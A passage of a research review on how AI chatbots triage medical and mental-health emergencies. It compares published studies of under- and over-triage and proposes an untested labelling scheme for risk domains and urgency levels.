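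Those 64 answers came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies and analysed them separately. The counts below are from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

| Emergency | Missed with symptoms only | Missed with test results |
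|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The 51.6% is a poor estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health would have missed among real users, because it depends so heavily on which scenarios the researchers picked. The rate would be 17% (33 of 192) if the textbook emergencies counted, and 88% if the researchers had used only the asthma case.

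The failure on asthma is still serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health noted that he could still speak in full sentences and advised him to see a doctor within a day or two. The psychiatric chatbots made a similar mistake when they treated the absence of a suicide plan as reassuring. In both studies, the patient was getting worse or not responding to treatment, but the model gave more weight to the fact that a particular danger sign had not yet appeared.

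OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that looks up medical literature before it answers, did better on the same cases. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that the tool under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies. All of those errors were in the versions that gave only symptoms, where the rate was 25%. The tool over-triaged 68% of the cases that people could manage at home, and declined to choose a level in 65 of 960 answers, none of which concerned an emergency. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health test.

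### What explains the gap?

The results range from 5.5% to 51.6%, and the studies differ in their cases, answer format and products.

Results clearly depend on which emergencies are tested. ChatGPT Health's miss rate ranged from 88% to zero depending on the illness. Most of the psychiatric emergencies were severe and described at length, so they were closer to the textbook cases than to the asthma attack. ChatGPT and Gemini also did well on conspicuous emergencies in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small comparison in which they caught all five, including a stroke and sepsis. NHS 111's online symptom checker caught four.

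The ChatGPT Health prompt required the model to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that this exam-like format produced much of the under-triage. They wrote an asthma case, gave it to five models with and without the forced choice, and counted how often each model recommended emergency care.

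| Model | Forced to pick a letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The effect is large for three of the models, but it did not carry over consistently to the original prompts. With those prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for the asthma case every time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 answers, roughly the reverse of their earlier results. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts helped some models and hurt others. Across all 17 of the team's own scenarios, writing the messages as a patient would and dropping the instructions raised accuracy only from about 64% to 70%.

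Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia. Language models wrote the study's scenarios, and two of the tested models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers.

Other results suggest that the format doesn't explain the whole gap. OpenEvidence answered the same prompts and missed far fewer emergencies. Weilnhammer and colleagues also made their chatbots pick a letter, and the results barely changed when they asked instead for one sentence of advice, without defining the levels. The chatbots caught 96% of emergencies and over-triaged 40% of all cases.

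Free text also has a weakness, since one reply can contain several recommendations. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gives the example of a user who wrote only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to sit down and sip water, then to call 911 if they had any of a long list of symptoms, and then asked several questions. A dizzy person may not be able to pick out the main recommendation from such a reply, even though a judge can. Forced choice shows which urgency level a model would commit to, while free text is closer to what users read.

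*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reused the ChatGPT Health vignettes to test models' judgments of urgency separately from their recommendations. Each model was asked for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all ranked the patients well, giving a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time. That range comes from the same two scenarios, and it fell to between 88% and 94% on a broader set that included borderline cases.

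The recommendations differed much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. The three larger models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, without more false alarms. Much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage therefore seems to come from too high a cut-off for recommending emergency care.

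The cut-off doesn't explain all the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. Nobody outside OpenAI can find out why, since the product's instructions to the model are secret and the version tested is no longer available. Yamin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft or did the research there, also found that a model's default cut-off changed with the amount of reasoning it did, so a developer could accidentally shift the cut-off by switching to a faster setting.

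Together, the tests suggest that ChatGPT Health had a high cut-off for judging a case urgent in January 2026, and that the asthma scenario revealed it. The forced choice may have made the result worse.

### Reassuring friends and an erratic crisis banner

A friend's opinion that "it's nothing serious" usually shouldn't affect triage, but it influenced ChatGPT Health. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in borderline cases, the recommended level shifted in 13% of answers when the message included a friend's comment, whether reassuring or falsely alarming, compared with 3% when it didn't. Only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care. OpenEvidence was not noticeably affected.

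The patient's race and sex had no clear effect on ChatGPT Health's answers. In the clear cases that needed care within two days, it under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The study was too small to rule out a racial difference, because the results are consistent with a true gap anywhere from 8 points in one direction to 14 points in the other.

ChatGPT Health also responded inconsistently to suicidal thoughts, for which it can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which don't indicate whether someone is suicidal. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner, including just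 one of the six in which the person had a method in mind.

All 32 answers recommended that the 27-year-old see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers accepted as correct. The text and the helpline banner probably come from separate systems. If so, a developer has to test both, because the model can judge urgency correctly and the user may still not see the helpline.

### Earlier tests on suicide

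A study by Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had already found that chatbots behaved inconsistently at the middle levels of risk. The researchers put 30 questions about suicide, in five risk levels, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, identifies the models as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

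ChatGPT and Claude always gave a direct answer to the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Between these extremes, responses varied by question and by chatbot. This resembles the weak results at the middle level in the psychiatric study, but the two studies measured different things. The RAND clinicians rated how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts (Euronews, 2025). A student writing an essay could therefore ask a question with a very high rating, and a person in immediate danger could ask one with a low rating. Someone in danger also needs to be directed to help, so declining the question is not enough.

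The same review describes an experiment closer to triage, in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini assessed cases of suicidal veterans. Compared with mental health professionals, the chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o nevertheless recommended hospital for every veteran, so its risk ratings had no visible effect on its advice.

### Newer models

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent test of consumer products, which took place in July 2026. The researchers used the public websites of three chatbots to ask them 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described someone who needed emergency care at once. Respiratory physicians scored the free-text answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

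| Chatbot | Emergencies under-triaged | Major safety errors, all questions | Consistent when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% | 3.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% | 6.0% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 22% | 10.0% | 84.7% |

These rates are well below 51.6%, but a forced choice can't explain them, because there was none. Breathing problems may be unusually difficult to judge from text, since a nurse would look at how hard the patient was working to breathe. The same chatbots might do better on other emergencies.

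Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on a wider range of complaints, including cases where the right response was to ask for more information. "Urgent" here includes same-day care as well as emergencies. In each cell, the first figure is for the patient's message alone, and the second is for the same message with a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases called urgent |
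|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7%, then 9.8% | 18.3%, then 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6%, then 13.7% | 10.1%, then 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9%, then 11.8% | 26.6%, then 14.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1%, then 37.3% | 2.8%, then 6.0% |

The instruction helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both measures, but GPT-5.4 Mini missed twice as many urgent cases with it. The instruction also made most models quicker to recommend a doctor to people who could have looked after themselves. Only 51 of the test messages were urgent, so small differences between models mean little. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and sorted every model's answers into categories. A length limit may also have cut off some recommendations. When the models had all the information about a case at once, they chose the right action 59% of the time on average without the instruction and 74% with it.

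Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But newer models have not always judged urgency better. In the psychiatric study, accuracy rose by 25 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell by 5 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

Explicit rules may help more than a newer model. *ALLMTS* (2026) describes a triage system that combines GPT-5.2 with external rules. Its developers compared it with two older methods that rely on the model's own knowledge, using GPT-5.2 for all three and testing them on the same 50 scenarios. The system with rules got 98% right. The older methods got 58% and 70% right, and their most common mistake was to classify urgent cases as emergencies. The test was small, and the developers were evaluating their own system.

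Definitions of the urgency levels alone don't seem to be enough. The chatbots Weilnhammer and colleagues tested were slightly less accurate with them (53%) than without them (59%). If rules help, the useful part may be the specific signs that decide each level, like the discriminators on the Manchester triage charts.

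## Which categories and urgency levels should an assistant use?

Assistants usually rank cases correctly by urgency but put the cut-offs between levels in the wrong places. To correct the cut-offs, developers must first decide which levels to use and which kinds of danger to look for. Three published schemes offer a starting point, but none covers all five risk domains or states how soon each person needs help.

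### Three existing schemes

Bolpagni and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers questions in rounds and sees the group's earlier answers before answering again. Of the 52 experts who began, 39 finished. The panel kept an area of concern only if at least 70% of the experts rated it relevant and their ratings were close together. For each of the 14 remaining areas, the experts chose the least that a mental health chatbot should do.

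| Minimum response | Areas |
|---|---|
| Give emergency contact details | Suicidal thoughts; suicidal intention and attempts; harassment and abuse |
| Suggest a mental health professional | Psychotic symptoms; aggression towards people; self-harm; eating disorders; bullying; depressive symptoms; substance addiction; post-traumatic stress; behavioural addictions |
| Offer self-help techniques | Anxious symptoms |
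| Listen with empathy | Isolation and lack of support |

The panel also ranked the areas by priority, but the ranking is a poor guide to urgency. Abuse came eleventh, below isolation in fifth, even though abuse calls for emergency contact details and isolation only for a listener.

The article is inconsistent about psychosis. According to its text, the panel dropped psychotic and manic symptoms because experts doubted that a chatbot could detect them reliably from text, but its final table ranks psychotic symptoms third. The researchers had split psychosis into two areas after the first round, so the panel may have dropped one and kept the other. Mania is missing either way. The experts' doubt is reasonable and implies that a chatbot would make many mistakes with such a category, but without one it would have no rule for these cases.

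Nearly all the panellists were Italian, about two-thirds had five years of experience or less, and only two of those who finished were medical experts. A panel of emergency doctors, or one from a country with different crisis services, might have chosen other areas and responses.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) sorts single messages into six categories of crisis: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety or panic, thoughts of violence, problems with drugs or alcohol, and dangerous risk-taking. Everything else is "no crisis". Four experts labelled the same 206 messages, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.55. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" about half the time. They also often disagreed about whether risky behaviour amounted to a crisis.

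The same study tested how five models replied to 2,044 messages. GPT-4o mini assigned each message a category and graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of replies it judged harmful ranged from 0.3% for GPT-5 nano to 2.8% for Grok 4 Fast. Grok 4 Fast's rate was much higher for messages about self-harm, at 17.5%. The grades are approximate, since GPT-4o mini came within one point of a human expert 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two experts. It also graded each reply by the criteria for the category it had assigned, so a wrong category could lead to a wrong grade.

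OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides for three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI. Each guide explains what to look for in a conversation and how the model should reply. Automated graders then checked how often replies followed the guide in more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area.

| Area | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
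|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The largest gains partly reflect how OpenAI chose the test cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. The older model was therefore bound to score badly on them, and a different model would probably have scored higher even without a general improvement. Scores rose less on two existing self-harm tests, from 87% to 93% for conversations about intent and from about 80% to 89% for requests for instructions.

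Clinicians who rated the replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. At 74% agreement, kappa would be 0.48 if they approved half the replies, but only 0.19 if they approved 80%. Neither the compliance scores nor the clinicians' ratings show whether ChatGPT judged urgency correctly.

| | Bolpagni and colleagues | Arnaiz-Rodriguez | OpenAI's three guides |
|---|---|---|---|
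| Self-harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Violence to others | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intoxication and withdrawal | Addiction only | Yes | No |
| Psychosis and mania | Psychosis unclear, mania no | No | Yes |
| Physical illness | No | No | No |
| Time-based urgency levels | No | No | None published |

### Should categories name symptoms, diagnoses or dangers?

The Delphi panel preferred symptoms partly because people often have several overlapping problems that don't fit a single disorder. It didn't follow this preference throughout, since its list still includes "eating disorders" and "substance addiction".

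An assistant can record a diagnosis as a fact the user reported without making it a category. This addresses the best argument for using diagnoses as categories, which is that an existing condition can change the urgency. For example, vomiting is more dangerous for someone with type 1 diabetes, and three nights without sleep are more worrying in someone with bipolar disorder.

A label that correctly describes a person's symptoms can still leave out the danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues built their cases from nine psychiatric presentations, such as depression or an eating disorder, and nine separate dangers, including self-neglect, exploitation, financial ruin and harm to dependants. For example, a depressed mother may have no thoughts of suicide but be unable to get out of bed to feed her baby. The label "depressive symptoms" would not show that the baby is at risk.

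A developer should also look for harm that other people do to the user. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) lists seven kinds of crisis for labelling Reddit posts, including domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. A scheme that covers only violence by the user would have no category for a message from someone whose partner is breaking down the bathroom door.

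### One list, or separate labels for danger and urgency?

A single list is quicker to learn and can link each category directly to a response, but almost every category contains both urgent and routine cases. For self-harm, the Delphi list's response is to suggest seeing a professional, whether the user has old scars or is bleeding now. For anxious symptoms, it is to suggest self-help techniques, which would not have been enough for the person with severe panic whose emergency seven chatbots missed. The panel set only minimum responses, so a chatbot may do more, but the list doesn't specify when it should.

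Labeling domain, urgency and modifiers separately keeps the number of terms small. Five domains, four urgency levels and four yes-or-no modifiers make 13 terms to define. A flat list that covered every combination would need 5 × 4 × 2⁴ = 320 categories.

The drawback is that raters have to make more judgements about each message, and they can disagree on each one. Urgency is usually harder to judge, as the Mexico City study of psychiatric triage found, but tying each discriminator to one level removes some of the disagreement.

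*A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (Steenstra and Bickmore, 2025) first divides risk by timing. "Immediate risk" covers any imminent danger, including suicidal intent with a plan and means, threats to others and acute psychosis. "Potential risk" covers gradual changes from the user's own baseline, such as growing hopelessness or over-dependence on the chatbot. Steenstra and Bickmore suggest paying attention when a factor moves by more than one point on a ten-point scale, but say this threshold has no empirical basis yet.

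Their division helps classify emotional reliance, one of OpenAI's three areas. Dependence on an assistant can harm someone over months, but it rarely means they need urgent help, so developers should monitor it separately from triage. If a dependent user writes that they will kill themselves when the company retires their favourite model, the urgent risk is self-harm.

### How many urgency levels?

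Clinicians agree least about cases in the middle. Weilnhammer and colleagues wrote 112 cases, with equal numbers for each urgency level, and gave them to clinicians. Of these, 62 received a clear verdict, with 29 rated as emergencies, 9 as cases for the next 24 to 48 hours, 6 as cases for the next week and 18 as routine. Most cases written for the middle levels therefore either got no clear verdict or were placed in a neighbouring level.

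One response is to use only two levels, emergency and everything else. Raters could then disagree only about the boundary that matters most, but a teenager with suicidal thoughts and no plan would get the same label as an adult who has slept badly since changing jobs. Merging only the two middle levels is less drastic, but someone who needs help tomorrow might wait six days.

More levels allow finer distinctions, as on the seven-level UK Mental Health Triage Scale, but each extra level adds a boundary to judge. Services that use the UK scale have staff to meet its different response times, whereas an assistant can only recommend a time.

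Four levels are a reasonable compromise if developers apply some boundaries more strictly than others. When clinicians are split between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "within a week", a test can accept either answer, and the assistant can choose the earlier one when in doubt. Both usually lead to an appointment. The boundary between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours" needs a strict definition, because a mistake there can leave someone alone overnight when they need an ambulance.

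### One label or several?

Arnaiz-Rodriguez allows only one category per message, which makes scoring simple and sends each message to one place. But "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep" could belong to self-harm or intoxication, and a rater who must choose one can't record that uncertainty.

Byun and colleagues allow several labels per post, and about 10% of the posts in their test set have more than one. OpenAI also reports that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk. Byun and colleagues limit the overlap by keeping only the most serious of any closely related labels. For example, if a post describes current suicidal thoughts both with and without intent, raters record only the label for thoughts with intent.

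It is safer to let the most urgent finding set the urgency level and to record the other domains too. Someone who has stopped eating because he believes his food is poisoned may need a doctor today for the starvation. If the record lists only physical illness, the doctor may treat that and send him home still believing his food is poisoned.

With longer lists, a model can have high accuracy and still miss many important labels. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (Badawi, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) expanded the issue list of Kids Help Phone, a Canadian crisis service, from 19 labels to 39. A language model applied the new labels with 96% accuracy but found only about two-thirds of those that all three experts had ranked in their top two. Accuracy was high mainly because most of the 39 labels don't apply to any given conversation,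 and leaving them off counted as correct.

When the researchers asked the model for short free-text phrases, it produced some that none of the 39 labels covered, such as "forced marriage" and "runaway youth". Experts judged that 81% of the phrases fitted their conversations. A developer can therefore keep the list short and add a brief note for anything it leaves out. The note should not determine the urgency level by itself, because about one phrase in five was wrong.

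### When the message doesn't contain enough information

Arnaiz-Rodriguez's data include the question "How do I cause ringing in someone's ears?", which GPT-4o mini labelled "violent thoughts". The person may have wanted to hurt someone or been curious about tinnitus. The scheme offers only a crisis category or "no crisis", so any label for this question is a guess.

Byun and colleagues told raters to leave a post unlabelled unless it contained clear signs of a crisis. This makes sense for a benchmark, which needs dependable examples, but an assistant that used the same rule for triage would treat every unclear message as safe.

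An explicit "not enough information" label avoids both problems, but raters could use it to escape hard decisions, leaving dangerous cases unexamined. Two rules would limit this. First, raters must name the missing fact and the urgency levels it could lead to. Second, if the known facts already justify a level, raters must assign it, even if the missing fact might raise it. For example, a rater can decide that an old man who has suddenly become confused needs help now without knowing the cause.

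### A worked scheme

The following scheme is a synthesis of these sources and the clinical tools, and nobody has tested it as a whole. For each conversation, the assistant or a human rater records:

1. **Domain:** self-harm, violence, intoxication, psychosis or physical illness. More than one may apply.
2. **Urgency level:** now, within 24 to 48 hours, within a week, or routine.
3. **Modifiers:** the person at risk is a minor, intoxicated or alone, or the user is reporting for someone else.
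4. **Missing fact:** the question whose answer could change the level.
5. **Note:** a sentence with the facts behind the decision.

The most urgent finding in any domain decides the level.

The levels follow the definitions that Weilnhammer and colleagues gave their chatbots. "Now" means emergency help at once. The two middle levels mean a clinician should assess the user within the stated time. "Routine" means self-care or an appointment the user already has. At every level below "now", the assistant should also tell the user which changes would mean seeking help sooner.

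The stated times are maximums. Someone who stopped heavy drinking yesterday and is shaking may need a doctor today, so the rater would choose "within 24 to 48 hours" and write "today" in the note.

The domains are of different kinds. Self-harm is something a person may do, psychosis is a state of mind, and intoxication can be either the danger itself or something that worsens another danger. This inconsistency is acceptable because the domain mainly determines which questions to ask next. Intoxication includes withdrawal and poisoning, psychosis includes mania, and violence covers both threats by the user and harm someone else is doing to them. Some signs, such as being unable to eat, drink or stay safe, count in every domain and when no domain fits.

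If the person at risk is a minor, intoxicated or alone, that can raise the urgency level but never lower it. A person who may become drowsy is in more danger with nobody there to wake them, but having someone there doesn't make an overdose safe. When the user is reporting for someone else, the urgency stays the same, but what the assistant can ask changes, since the user may be able to see the person but not know what they are thinking.

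The six messages below are invented.

| Message | Domain | Modifiers | Level | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep." | Self-harm or intoxication | None known | Not enough information: routine to now | What the person took, and how much |
| "Help me write the goodbye letter my narrator leaves her sister in chapter 12." | None | None | No risk signal | Nothing suggests that anyone is in danger |
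| "Dad is 81. He was fine at breakfast, now he's seeing people in the garden and doesn't know me." | Physical illness, psychosis | Reporting for someone else | Now | Confusion that began within hours |
| "im 15 and i keep thinking about killing myself. not tonight. dont tell my mum" | Self-harm | Minor | Within 24 to 48 hours | Suicidal thoughts, with no plan or action reported |
| "Been drinking since lunch. My ex drops the kids off at 8 and I swear I'll kill him this time." | Violence | Intoxicated | Now | A threat to kill a particular person within hours |
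| "I've felt flat since March and keep missing work. I'm eating fine and I don't want to die." | None of the five | None | Within a week | Months of low mood that now affects work |

The novelist's request contains no risk signal. This differs from "routine" because routine cases still involve a problem. But if the user had written an hour earlier that her own sister would be better off without her, the letter might not be fiction, and the assistant should ask whether it is.

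Byun and colleagues label only what users report about themselves, so they would not label the message about the father. But a confused man is unlikely to write to an assistant himself, and his daughter or son may be the only person who can get him help.

The 15-year-old's urgency level is "within 24 to 48 hours" on the facts so far. "Not tonight" doesn't lower the level, and the assistant still has to ask whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. A "yes" would raise the level to "now".

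The last message shows a gap in the scheme, because low mood is a real problem that fits none of the five domains. A sixth domain for distress would cover it, but might also include many of the "anxiety crisis" cases on which experts disagreed. It seems better to let a message have an urgency level without a domain. If the same person had felt flat for four days after a break-up and was still working, the level would be routine.

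Letting the most urgent finding decide also increases false alarms. Suppose an assistant checks a harmless message against all five domains, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly returning "now". If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The list of signs that lead to "now" should therefore be short, and developers should test each sign separately.

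### Testing the labels before use

If two trained people can't apply a label consistently, a model's score on that label means little. The basic test of consistency is double rating, in which two people label the same messages without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Raters should come from emergency medicine, mental health and poison centres, and from more than one country, so that the guide doesn't depend on the habits of one profession or country.

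Written definitions need checking for contradictions first. Byun and colleagues define "active" suicidal ideation as mentioning intent, a method or preparation, and match it to the top two levels of suicidal thoughts on the Columbia scale. But thinking about a method without any intent is level 3 on that scale, which they class as "passive", so a rater could defend either label for a post describing such thoughts.

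Byun and colleagues then had two experts label 60 posts, discuss their disagreements, revise the guide and repeat the exercise twice with new posts. They report that consistency improved, but their figures are mixed.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| Mean kappa | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Mean AC1 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Average overlap between the two raters' labels | 76% | 74% | 76% |

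Kappa fell and AC1 rose largely because many labels were rare by the third round, when the experts had separate labels for past and ongoing events. For past self-harm, AC1 was 0.93 and kappa was −0.03. These figures fit a batch in which one rater marked three posts and the other marked a different one. Neither statistic is much use when it rests on four posts, so a developer should publish the counts next to any statistic.

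Testing a rare label requires choosing messages deliberately. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 50 of them at random would take about 500,000 messages. Developers can search for likely examples, but searches find the obvious ones most easily, so they should add indirect messages written by clinicians or by people who have been through a crisis. They should also add harmless messages that look alarming, such as song lyrics and crime fiction. Even with 50 cases of a label, 70% agreement has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

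Kappa from such a collection doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, where the labels are much rarer. A more direct measure of agreement on the most urgent level is the number of messages both raters marked "now" divided by the number that at least one rater marked "now". Developers should calculate it separately for each domain, since good agreement about overdoses could hide poor agreement about threats.

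Disagreements between raters show which parts of the guide to fix. If raters choose different domains but the same urgency level, the mistake may do little harm. If they often split between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", the guide probably needs a clearer rule for telling the two apart. If they still can't separate two labels after several revisions, the developer should merge them. The final test should use messages the raters haven't discussed, because otherwise it partly measures their memory.

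Using a model to find mistakes in human labels can bias those labels. Byun and colleagues sent 131 of their 600 test posts back to an expert because the original labels differed from those of GPT and Claude. This corrects some mistakes, but it misses any that the humans and the models share, and it changes only labels that the models disputed. Reviewing a random sample of the other posts as well would show how common shared errors are.

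Raters can also agree closely and still be wrong. The psychologists whom Steenstra and Bickmore interviewed warned that patients conceal things and that text lacks tone, facial expression and posture. Two raters may both label a message routine because its author left out an important fact. With users' consent, developers could compare some labels with what a clinician finds when speaking to those users.

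In Arnaiz-Rodriguez's study, GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly more (average kappa 0.65) than they agreed with one another (0.55). This doesn't show that the model is a better judge. If four experts err in different directions and a model usually gives the most common answer, it will agree with each of them more often than they agree with one another. GPT-4o mini's labels barely changed when the researchers ran it again (kappa 0.94), but it could have repeated the same mistakes.

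## How should an assistant ask for missing facts and follow risk through a conversation?

An assistant can judge risk only from the facts it has, and users leave a lot out. Most tests avoid this problem by supplying complete messages, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people supply the facts. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers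 also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the people using models, and was better at naming a relevant condition. The models alone were not very good at choosing dispositions, so the gap between model and user is much smaller for urgency than in the first column. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were.

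The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. When two users described the same bleeding around the brain in similar words, a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

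The data are from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, so they could have said more or less than real patients would. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the results improved and only weakly predicted how the real participants had done. This is a problem for research on longer conversations, because most of it uses simulated users.

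### Choosing the next question

An assistant should first ask the question whose answer would most change the urgency level. To find it, the assistant can list the likely answers to each possible question and work out the urgency level each answer would lead to. If they all lead to the same level, the question can wait, even if a doctor would need the answer for a diagnosis.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote a case that opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The levels below are illustrative.

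| Question | A reassuring answer | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you eat? | "Just toast": routine | "Old chicken": routine |
| Can you keep water down? | "Yes": routine | "Not since last night": a doctor today |
| Do you have a long-term illness or take regular medicine? | "No": routine | "I skipped my insulin": now |

The patient in this case has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis. The assistant should ask about illness and medicine first, even though the message points to food.

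The researchers ran four cases like this on one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In nine of the 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None did so when the models were given a short instruction to begin with the questions most likely to change the urgency. But even with that instruction, only one of the three models asked about illnesses in its first reply to the vomiting message, and none asked specifically about diabetes. In a further test, a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about. The patient revealed the diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. These few runs suggest that a model can learn to ask questions before advising and still leave out the most important one.

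In a larger test, CARE-Bench, Hua and colleagues found that models often don't ask for missing facts. The test included 74 messages for which the right response was to ask for more information. On average, models did so 19% of the time, or 33.5% when told to be brief and safe. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment. For the user who wrote only "I feel dizzy", weakness on one side of the body would have made the case an emergency, while a skipped meal and a quick recovery might have needed only self-care.

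Missing facts also make diagnosis much less accurate. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), one model's accuracy on three sets of medical cases was 58% to 69% with limited information and 86% to 91% with all of it. But simply telling models to ask more questions may not close the gap. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which models diagnosed less accurately when researchers prompted them to ask follow-up questions.

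A developer could instead take the questions from a fixed protocol, as poison centres and telephone nurses do. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system that finds a medical flowchart matching the patient's complaint and then works through its questions. Clinicians can check a flowchart in advance, but not questions that a model makes up during the conversation. However, the chosen chart may leave out an important question. A chart for food poisoning, for example, might never mention insulin. Including a question about illnesses and medicines on every chart, as Manchester does with its general discriminators, would reduce that risk.

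### One message, three questions

Each answer leads to the next question. For example, when a user writes "I took my pills and now I just want to sleep", the assistant first covers the danger signs, then asks what the user took and whether it was more than usual. The answer could put the user at either end of the urgency scale.

If the user replies "all of them", the assistant should advise emergency help at once. If the reply is "my normal sleeping tablet, and some wine", an overdose looks less likely, but alcohol and a sedative together can make someone dangerously drowsy. The assistant should then ask how much they drank and whether anyone is with them. If the user says "A glass with dinner, my husband's here", the assistant should refer them to a pharmacist or poison centre. If they say "Most of a bottle, I'm on my own and I can hardly keep my eyes open", it should advise emergency help.

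Suppose it was one glass. The third question is about the words "I just want to sleep", which may mean the user is tired or that they don't want to wake up. The assistant can say it isn't sure which they mean and ask directly whether they are having thoughts of killing themselves. "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" is worse because it encourages the user to say no. If the user says yes, the assistant should ask what they have done today and check again what they took.

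### When advice should come before questions

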